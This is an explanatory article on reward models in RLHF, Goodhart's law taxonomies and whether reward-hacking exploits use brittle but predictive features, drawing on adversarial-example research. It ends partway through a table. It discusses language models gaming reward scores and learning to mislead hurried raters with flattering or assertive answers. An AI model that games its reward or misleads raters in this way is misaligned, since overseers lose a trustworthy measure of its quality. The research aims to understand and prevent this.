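# Brittle but predictive features in reward models, and the kinds of Goodhart failure they cause

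## Reward models, proxy scores and the kinds of Goodhart failure

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that the answer people would prefer gets the higher score, and then use the scores to train or steer a language model. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) explains the practical need for a reward model. Reinforcement learning makes a system's outputs more likely when they earn a reward, and it requires far more judgments than people can give one by one, so a model trained to predict those judgments supplies them instead.

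A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Training a language model against a proxy can go wrong when the model finds exploits, which are answers or ways of answering that score high without being good. Overoptimisation means continuing to raise the proxy score after real quality has stopped rising. The RLHF Book's course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* gives two examples, a long, confident answer that is no more helpful than a short one, and the repetition of rare tokens (tokens are the word fragments from which language models build text) that happen to trigger some quirk left over from the reward model's training. People do often like thorough, confident answers, so the first exploit looks like a real pattern pushed too far, while the second looks like plain error. How far this impression is correct is disputed, and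 much of the dispute is about how the scores are produced.

### Training a reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Developers still follow the same basic stages, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives as the standard pipeline. They first fine-tune a language model on human-written examples of the task. They then sample several answers to each prompt, show a rater two of them and record which one the rater picks. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. To build the reward model, they added a final layer to the fine-tuned language model that outputs a single number. That layer starts with random weights, so the scores are meaningless until the model is trained on the comparisons.

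A formula links scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. If A leads by two points, the penalty is 0.13 when the rater picked A and 2.13 when the rater picked B. Christiano and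 colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make slips at a roughly constant rate however obvious the better option is, so no predicted probability can exceed 95%.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and researchers have to choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

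The formula also doesn't include the rater's reasons. Anything that helps predict the choice lowers the penalty, whether or not it made the answer better. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, a network that adds points for length will predict better than one that ignores it, so training will move the weights toward rewarding length.

### True value, label and proxy score

People who write about reward models often use "quality" to mean three different things. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol. In one of the paper's tasks, answering questions about long passages, the true value of an answer is whether it is correct, which three to five people had determined with no time limit. The label is the verdict of one person with three minutes to decide. The proxy score is the number that a reward model gives.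 In one version of the experiment, that reward model had learned from preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public service where users compare the outputs of two chatbots.

Labels diverge from true value when raters are hurried or easily swayed. Wen and colleagues list assertive, flattering and wordy answers among those that people wrongly approve. Stiennon and colleagues worried about the same gap because an earlier project on summaries had produced a model whose output the hired labellers liked but the researchers thought was fairly poor. Stiennon's team therefore trained its own labellers closely and kept checking how often labellers and researchers agreed.

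The proxy score differs from the label for other reasons. A reward model has limited capacity, and it learns from a small number of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of answers. When a fluent wrong answer fools the raters and also scores high, the reward model has accurately predicted a flawed label. A high score for a string of rare tokens that any rater would reject is a prediction error.

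Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat these as two separate sources of overoptimisation and study only the gap between the reward model and the labels. They replace the human raters with a large, fixed reward model, whose output they call the gold score, and train smaller reward models on its choices. Because the gold score provides both the labels and the true values, mistakes by human raters cannot affect the results.

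Besides learned reward models, the proxies in use include rule-based checks, which test whether a final answer matches a known solution, and language models prompted to act as judges (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Even rule-based checks are incomplete, because automatic marking of mathematics typically ignores the intermediate steps and tests of computer code cover only some of the ways a program can fail (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026).

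### Two ways of optimising, and a measure of distance

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n. The language model produces n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This filters the language model's output without changing the model itself.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. An algorithm (most often one called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the weights step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score as they did this. For an answer y to a prompt x, the full reward was

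$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

where the fraction compares the probability of y under the model in training with its probability under the fine-tuned model they started from, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps its answers close to those that the reward model met in training.

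The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the new model and the old is the average of that log ratio over the answers the new model produces. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model concentrates on answers that the old one rarely gave. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a procedure that draws answers from the old model until one falls in some chosen set. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of the probability that a single answer from the old model falls in that set.

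For best-of-n a short calculation gives the distance. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the fraction of the old model's answers that score no higher than a given one. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers its density is $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which selection has multiplied that answer's probability. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor, log n + (n − 1) log u, over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n among them,

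$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 1,000, the logarithm is 6.908 and the fraction is 0.999, so the difference is about 5.9 nats. In OpenAI's interpretation, this is equivalent to restricting the old model to a set of answers that it would sample from about once in 370 tries. The logarithm grows slowly, so reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000. Researchers who want to go further generally use reinforcement learning.

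The formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, though many papers have used it as an exact equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound and gives a counterexample to equality, a model with only two possible answers, each with probability one half. However large n gets, best-of-n can at most make the better answer certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when repeats among the n samples are very unlikely. If no single answer has a probability above one in a billion, the paper's result puts the error at n = 1,000 below 0.002 nats, so the correction hardly matters for long answers.

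KL divergence has a more serious weakness as a measure of optimisation, and Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different methods. A model can drift far from its starting point in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

### Four ways a proxy fails

These problems are known generally as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) argues that the law covers at least four mechanisms and illustrates each with basketball. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the four more formally.

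Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a proxy also selects for noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, picking the candidate with the highest proxy selects partly for a high goal value and partly for a favourable error, so the true value tends to fall short of the score. Height helps in basketball, but the best player in Garrabrant's example is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. Selecting on the proxy is still worthwhile because taller candidates are better on average, though by less than their height suggests. With a reward model, the top-scoring answer out of a thousand is probably a good one that also benefited from a favourable scoring error.

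In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy to values where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Height usually predicts basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″ (2.72 m), would have struggled to play. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of this failure. Either the learned relation was a simplification that was good enough for ordinary cases, or it was right for ordinary cases but a different process governs the extreme ones. Gao and colleagues give an example for reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep adding points for length well after extra length stops helping.

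Causal Goodhart arises when proxy and goal are correlated and someone raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. In the basketball example, height is now the goal and skill is the proxy. A person who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball, but playing does not make them taller. Garrabrant's test for this variety is that it disappears when one only selects cases where the proxy is already high. Selecting skilled players does yield tall people. Manheim and Garrabrant add the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without improving learning. For a reward model, suppose that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A language model that learns to write longer answers with no more information gets a higher reward without improving their quality.

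Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with its own goals learns which proxy is in use and makes it coincide with those goals. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. In the case of reward models, the agent would be a language model whose goal differs from its developers' and that deliberately shapes its answers to suit the reward model. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because they judged their models too weak for such strategies. "Adversarial" has a different meaning in "adversarial example", an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. There, the adversary is whoever altered the input, and the model need not have any goals.

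Later writers use the four names loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which deals with AI agents that write software, defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure, and gives the example of an agent that makes code fast but unmaintainable. Under the 2017 definitions, a correlation that breaks under strong optimisation is extremal. In the regressional kind, the correlation holds but the true value falls short of what the proxy suggests. Gao and colleagues describe causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional kind. Two papers that report the same kind of failure may therefore be describing different mechanisms.

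### Two questions about any exploit

A language model may learn to write long answers because its reward model scores them highly. Whether raters chose the longer answer more often than not in the reward model's training data is a separate question from what went wrong when the language model made its answers longer. Even if length predicted raters' choices well, the failure could come from noise in the scores, from lengths that no rater had seen, or from added length that no longer brought information with it. Looking at the exploit also isn't enough to tell whether the pattern held in the data. A string of odd tokens looks like an error, but a network can pick up regularities that no person would notice.

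Research on adversarial examples and research on Goodhart's law developed largely separately. The first, which studied image classifiers, produced the theory that attackers exploit features that are brittle but do predict the correct label in the training data. The second produced a vocabulary for the ways a proxy can fail. Neither Garrabrant's essay nor his later paper with Manheim discusses adversarial examples. The paper's machine-learning examples concern models that are too simple for their data or that receive inputs outside the range they were trained on. Gao and colleagues applied the Goodhart vocabulary to reward models, but they do little with the connection to adversarial robustness beyond mentioning it as a closely related field.

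## The case that exploits use real but brittle patterns in the data

Adversarial examples for image classifiers usually involve changes too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that they cause errors because the classifier relies on patterns that really do predict the correct label, but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so a tail or a pair of ears counts for no more than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well, even one that no person can see. Earlier researchers had tended to treat the errors as aberrations arising from the vast number of possible images or from chance patterns in a limited training set.

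### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal version concerns images x with a label y of +1 or −1, for instance cat and dog. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that across the data it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature ρ-useful, for a positive number ρ, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

where E stands for the average over the data. The product y·f(x) is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so a high average means that the feature is a good guide to the label.

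They then give an attacker a set Δ of allowed changes to each image. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for a positive γ, if it still tracks the label after the attacker has picked the most damaging change δ for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) calls the left-hand side of the second condition the feature's robust usefulness. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Its robust usefulness is therefore negative, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

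Two measurements can predict a label equally well and still differ greatly in robustness. Suppose one measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each average, and another is the same signal shrunk tenfold, averaging +0.1 and −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. After rescaling, both have a usefulness of 0.89. If an attacker can move either measurement by 0.2, the large one keeps a robust usefulness of 0.72, but the small one drops to −0.89, because 0.2 is the whole distance between the average cat and the average dog. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general result of this type for classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, where a classifier is vulnerable to the extent that the measure of distance that matters in the data differs from the one that limits the attacker.

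Ordinary training cannot tell the two measurements apart. In the paper's simplified model, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and answers according to the sign of the total. The simplest training loss for such a classifier is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y \cdot \Big(b + \sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

Raising the weight on a feature lowers this loss at a rate of E[y·f(x)], which is the feature's usefulness. This rate doesn't depend on how easily someone could alter the feature. Adversarial training instead computes the loss on the worst allowed version of each image. Considered on its own, a feature with negative robust usefulness then raises the loss at any positive weight, so training pushes the weight back down.

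### Filtering the brittle features out of the images

Ilyas and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. In one experiment, they tried to remove the brittle features from the training images, then trained a classifier in the ordinary way on the result.

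"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" started with an adversarially trained, or robust, network and treated the activations of its second-to-last layer as the features it uses. For each CIFAR-10 training image, it adjusted a different, randomly chosen image in 1,000 small steps until that image produced the same activations in the robust network as the original. The adjusted image kept the original's label. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, anything in it that the robust network ignored could no longer help predict the label.

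Ordinary training on these "robustified" images produced a classifier that got 85.4% of normal test images right, and 48.2% right when an attacker could move each image by a distance of up to 0.25, measured over colour values that run from 0 to 1. The same training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. In a control, the filtering used an ordinary network instead of the robust one, and the resulting classifier scored 87.7% and 0.8%. The training method was the same each time, so the difference in robustness came from the images. The difference persisted when the new classifier had a different architecture from the network used for filtering, which makes it unlikely that the images had just encoded the old network's weights.

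The filter removed only part of the vulnerability, however. Under the same attack, adversarial training on the original images gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for training on the robustified images. The gap widened under stronger attacks in a 2026 replication, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues). When the attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, accuracy fell to 2.0% for a classifier trained on robustified images, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks still manipulated predictive patterns, so the brittle features had returned despite the filter. The filtering experiment supports the claim that the data affect how vulnerable a classifier is, but it doesn't show that anyone can cleanly separate the brittle features from the rest.

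### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The more telling experiment does the reverse and trains a classifier on data where only the brittle features could help. It has five steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose a different target class, say frog.
3. Change the image slightly until the classifier answers "frog". For CIFAR-10 the total change could not exceed a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, that is about two brightness levels out of 255 for each value, so a person still sees a dog.
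4. Store the changed image under the label "frog".
5. Do this for the whole training set, train a fresh classifier only on the result, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

The team chose the targets in two ways. In one version, each image got a random target. In the other, each class's target was the next class on the list, so every cat image got the target "deer" and every dog image got "frog". The table shows accuracy on normal test images, alongside the figures from the 2026 replication.

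| Training data | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. To a person, the training data in the lower two rows look mislabelled. With random targets, the visible content of each picture is unrelated to its label, so the new classifier can learn almost nothing from it. With the fixed relabelling, a classifier that learned what a dog looks like would learn to call it a frog, and would get almost every normal dog wrong. Yet the classifier trained on the fixed relabelling got 43.7% of normal images right, and it could only have learned to do this from the perturbations.

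In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that the second classifier could succeed on normal images only if the perturbations contained patterns that also hold in unaltered images. If the first classifier had instead relied on a quirk that means nothing in natural images, an attacker could still exploit it, and a second classifier trained on the attacked images would learn it. But that second classifier would do no better than chance on normal images. In their view, this is why better regularisation or less overfitting won't make adversarial examples disappear.

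Two checks strengthen the result. Ilyas and colleagues retested the fixed-relabelling classifier against the shifted labels, in which a dog counts as a frog. It matched them 16.2% of the time, so it had mostly followed the perturbations rather than the visible content. They also built the same dataset with perturbations from a robust network, which should contain few brittle features. The new classifier scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

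The random-target version is more open to doubt. Its accuracy was still 25.2%, well above chance, when a robust network made the perturbations. Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) attributes part of the original figure to ordinary visible features that the attack adds to the images. Engstrom and colleagues accept that this leakage happens, but point out that the fixed relabelling controls for it because the visible features there indicate the wrong class. The lower figures in the bottom row of the table are therefore the stronger evidence.

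The experiment shows that attacks can work through real patterns, not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, and Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that don't use such patterns. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead trace adversarial examples to geometry, after finding that the images a network confidently assigns to one class extend in almost every possible direction. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that a major cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has units.

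### Why attacks on one network fool another

An image altered to fool one network often fools another trained separately, even one with a different design. This is called transfer, and it would be surprising if each network's mistakes were unique to it. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the data. Brittle features are patterns in the data, so networks trained on similar images are likely to learn similar ones, and an attack that flips such a feature will work on the networks that learned it.

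To test this, they trained five network architectures on the altered CIFAR-10 images with the fixed relabelling. Some architectures reached higher accuracy on normal test images than others. After ordinary training, those same architectures were also fooled more often by attacks made against the original network. Crawford and colleagues instead used perturbations designed not to fool a set of sister networks. A classifier trained on these reached 11.3% accuracy on normal images with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed relabelling, which is about chance. Training on perturbations that didn't transfer therefore didn't help a new network classify normal images.

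Crawford and colleagues also estimated how common each sort of attack is. For every successful attack on one network, they measured how much the altered image changed the predictions of four others that differed only in their random starting weights. When the attacker could change each colour value by 3 levels, about 40% of successful attacks barely affected the other four networks, compared with 0.2% at 8 levels. Small attacks often exploited weaknesses specific to one network, while larger ones relied almost entirely on patterns that the networks shared.

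In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful across training methods. They built CIFAR-10 datasets containing only robust or only non-robust features, then trained networks on them with labels and with three methods that learn from unlabeled images, for instance by filling in masked parts of a picture. They measured accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieved on normal images and took the worst result across the four methods. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. Attacks also transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark planted in the training data so that it goes with a certain label. Their result suggests that non-robust features hold little information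 beyond what predicts the labels, though the 2019 accuracy figures remain valid because these features still predict the labels of new images.

### From image labels to raters' choices

Training a reward model is mathematically very close to training the classifier in the 2019 paper. Each training item is a pair of answers, A and B, to the same prompt. Let y be +1 if the rater picked A and −1 if the rater picked B. The last layer of a reward model multiplies each activation φᵢ of the layer before it by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, so the gap between two scores is

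$$r(A) - r(B) = \sum_i w_i\,\big(\varphi_i(A) - \varphi_i(B)\big)$$

Each difference φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B), rescaled to a variance of 1, is a feature of the pair. Its average is 0 if the data list the two answers in random order. The model predicts that the rater will choose A when the sum is positive, which is the classifier's rule without the constant b.

The Bradley–Terry penalty affects features much as the simple loss does. While the last-layer weights are still near zero, the penalty increases each one at a rate of half its feature's usefulness, E[y·f]/2, so a feature that raters reliably favour gains weight whether or not it is easy to fake.

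For a reward model, an allowed change is one that doesn't affect an answer's true quality, such as padding, a compliment to the user or extra headings. The attacker is the process that searches for high scores, either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. It succeeds when it makes a worse answer score higher than a better one.

A worked case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a feature of answer pairs has a correlation of 0.6 with raters' choices, and that the optimiser can shift it by 1 unit, meaning one standard deviation, without affecting true value. In every pair it shifts the feature toward the answer that the rater rejected. This subtracts 1 from y·f, and the robust usefulness is

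$$0.6 - 1 = -0.4$$

The feature helped on the training data, but under optimisation it favours the worse answer on average. If an optimiser could shift the feature by only 0.5, its robust usefulness would be 0.1, and it would still favour the better answer on average.

The size of the damage also depends on how one measures the feature. If raters pick the longer answer in 80% of comparisons, and the feature is +1 when A is longer and −1 when B is, its usefulness is again 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2). But if the optimiser can always pad the rejected answer until it is longer, the feature always points to the wrong answer, and its robust usefulness is −1.

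Researchers can also plant a brittle feature in preference data. *InfAlign* (2024) added "Sure" to the start of the preferred answers in data about helpfulness, and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" in data about harmlessness, then tested reward models on pairs where the rejected answer had the phrase. Reward models with calibrated scores kept more of their accuracy than uncalibrated ones, which the paper interpreted as less reliance on the phrase. Because the phrase was planted, this result is only weak evidence of how many such features natural preference data contain.

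Recent work on reward models names more likely candidates. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists response length, formatting cues and agreement with the user. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common form of reward hacking amplifies surface traits like these, because producing them is easier than improving the reasoning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) connects reward models' shortcuts directly to the 2019 theory and adds that limited preference data can't distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives that fit the same comparisons.

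### What does not carry over

The clearest difference is how far the optimiser can move. The image experiments limit the attacker to changes that a person can barely see, while a language model in reinforcement learning has no such limit on any single answer. The KL penalty limits only its average drift. In the worked case, the optimiser's shift was 1 unit. If the shift can be 5 or 50 units, every feature that the optimiser can move without changing true value has negative robust usefulness, and the only robust features left are those that cannot rise unless the answer improves.

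Large shifts also risk extremal Goodhart failure, because the correlation of 0.6 applies only to the answers that raters compared. The altered images stayed close to real photographs, so the image experiments don't show what happens with answers very unlike any that raters compared.

There is also no agreed set of allowed changes for text. For images, researchers settled on small distances between colour values, although Engstrom and colleagues agree that these are "a very small subset" of the changes a classifier ought to withstand. Small edits to text are not safe in the same way, because adding the word "not" can reverse an answer's meaning, while rewriting every sentence may leave its value unchanged. It is also not obvious which changes preserve true value, since an extra paragraph of explanation can help one reader and be padding for another. Two researchers with different lists of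 allowed changes could therefore classify the same feature differently, and drawing up a list requires judging true value, which the reward model was supposed to do.

The theory also assumes that the label stays fixed when the input changes. That is reasonable for a photograph, because a dog with altered pixels is still a dog, but a rater's choice is less stable. Adding flattery to a wrong answer doesn't change its true value, but may persuade the rater to pick it. Flattery would then be a robust predictor of the label but a brittle predictor of true value. In Wen and colleagues' study, hurried raters wrongly approved assertive or flattering answers, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

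Finally, the brittle image features look like noise to people, and Ilyas and colleagues describe them as incomprehensible because they are brittle. Length and flattery, by contrast, are easy to recognise. The definition of a non-robust feature covers both kinds because it doesn't depend on what people can see, so looking strange doesn't make an exploit more likely to be a brittle pattern.

### What the theory predicts for reward models

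If exploits use real patterns, the features they exaggerate should predict raters' choices in comparisons that the reward model never saw. For a feature with a name, such as length, one can measure this directly. For features that nobody has identified, the fixed-relabelling experiment suggests a test:

- Take pairs of answers and optimise the rejected answer against a reward model until it scores higher than the preferred one, while checking that it has not improved.
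- Record the rejected answer as the winner in every pair.
- Train a fresh reward model on these pairs alone.
- Test it on ordinary human comparisons, where guessing gives 50%.

Everything of real value in such pairs points to the wrong answer, so an accuracy clearly above 50% would mean that the exploits carried true information about human preferences. An accuracy at or below 50% would count against the theory.

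Robust usefulness can't replace this test, because a feature that mixes good information with noise can have the same robust usefulness as a brittle pattern. Suppose that f = 0.8g + 0.6h, where g measures quality and has a usefulness of 0.75, while h is unrelated to quality and to g. Both have a variance of 1, and so does f. The usefulness of f is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as in the worked case. An optimiser that moves only h, by about 1.67 units, shifts f by 1 and again brings the robust usefulness to −0.4. In this case the optimiser is exploiting noise, since h never predicted quality. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions allow such mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule them out for images, because a classifier trained on attacks that moved only the useless part would not have generalised.

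The theory also predicts that exploits transfer. An exploit found against one reward model should raise the scores given by other reward models trained on similar comparisons, especially those that learn the same brittle features. Transfer may be limited to models trained in similar ways, since Li and colleagues found that their attacks transferred poorly between training methods. An exploit might work on many reward models trained on pairwise comparisons but fail on a language model prompted to act as a judge. Even similar training may not be enough, because *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. Successful transfer would not be conclusive evidence for the theory either, because two reward models built from the same pretrained language model could share an inherited flaw that has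 nothing to do with what raters prefer.

Removing the exploited features should also lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal images from 95.3% to 90.8%, as one would expect if it gave up some useful signals. The equivalent test for a reward model is to train it to ignore a feature such as length, then measure its accuracy on new comparisons. A drop would fit the theory, while unchanged or higher accuracy would suggest that the model had been fitting noise. Accuracy might not drop even if the theory is right, because Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which robust training finds a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. These tests also usually measure accuracy against raters' choices, so if raters favour length for its own sake, a reward model that ignores it will predict their choices less well but may still be a better judge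 of the answers.

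## The case that exploits are errors with no pattern behind them

A reward model returns a score for every possible answer, although its training comparisons cover only a tiny share of them. On the rival view, the other scores depend on accidents, which include the random weights that training started from, the pretrained language model underneath, and the limits on how much a network can represent. Some accidents raise a score and others lower it, and an optimiser that searches for high scores selects answers whose scores were raised. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on an online forum, compares such a network to a hastily written program that passes its tests but has bugs in the cases they didn't cover. A string of rare tokens could then score well for reasons unrelated to raters' preferences, since no rater ever judged such a string.

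The evidence starts with image classifiers. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on Ilyas and colleagues' paper, with the team's replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, independently reproduced the result of the relabelling experiment. Their objections therefore concern how to interpret it.

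### Attacks with nothing to learn from

A standard attack changes an image in small steps that make a classifier more confident in the wrong class. Nakkiran argued that each step mixes two ingredients. An attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, and blue really is a sign of a plane, because planes usually appear against the sky. The rest of the change exploits quirks of the one network under attack. To isolate the quirks, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights, then looked for changes that minimised

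$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

Here L is the usual classification loss, f is the network under attack, t is the wrong class, y is the correct class and the fᵢ are the ten other networks. The first term falls when f predicts t, and the second falls when the other ten predict y. A cue that the networks share, such as blue sky, lowers the first term but raises the second, so the search tends to avoid it.

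Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of attack. The table shows how often each attack produced the intended wrong answer and the accuracy of a new classifier trained only on the altered images.

| Attack and limit | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | New classifier, correct labels | New classifier, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 levels per colour value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
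| Nakkiran's, 8 levels per colour value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, total distance 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total distance 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks worked almost perfectly on their target but fooled no other network, and they did not help the new classifier trained on the attacked images to label normal ones. Its accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing because it learned what dogs and cats look like and attached the shifted labels to them.

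Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result. They said they had never meant to claim that "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs", and Ilyas and colleagues grant in a footnote that Nakkiran's examples do not exploit non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues still held that fixing such bugs would not be enough. They also said the new data supported their account of transfer, because Nakkiran's non-transferring, unlearnable examples fitted the trend they had found across architectures.

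Both kinds of example exist, but it is unclear which kind an ordinary optimiser finds. Nakkiran needed a special term to steer the search away from shared patterns. Without it, the attacks transferred and models could learn from them. Reinforcement learning against a single reward model has no such term, so it looks more like the standard attack. But a language model can move much further from its starting point than an altered image can, to answers where there may be no shared pattern left.

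### Overfitting and a gap in the definition

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which an attacker has no brittle pattern to exploit. Each image is almost uniformly black or white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and a little random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Overall brightness separates the two kinds even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. A network trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. But once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels forced it to bend its decision boundary sharply around individual images, which made it fragile. Engstrom and colleagues noted that networks trained on this dataset stay robust if there is no label noise or overfitting.

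Preference data are noisy in a similar way, since raters make mistakes and disagree. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, about 5% of the labels are wrong, half the rate in the toy dataset. A reward model trained until it fits every wrong label could give very different scores to two nearly identical answers, and a search for high scores would find the higher-scoring one. Stopping training earlier would then fix the problem without making the model less accurate on ordinary answers.

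Nakkiran also objects that the 2019 definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. For a reward model, let f measure whether an answer is accurate, and let f′ be the same measure except that any answer containing a certain rare token counts as accurate. If the token never appears in the comparisons, f and f′ predict raters' choices equally well. An optimiser can raise f′ at will by inserting the token, so f′ counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though the exploit reflects no pattern in the data. The definition therefore can't settle the dispute, so the relabelling experiment has to. A model trained on exploits of f′ would learn only that the token is good, which wouldn't help it on ordinary answers.

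### What the relabelling test can pick up by mistake

Goh asked whether ordinary, robust cues could explain why a classifier learns from images with the wrong labels. The mechanism is simple in a two-class example from the team's reply. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random target labels the feature starts out unrelated to the label. The attack then moves it up in every image with the target "cat" and down in every image with the target "dog":

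| Image | Target "cat" | Target "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.1 | 0.9 |
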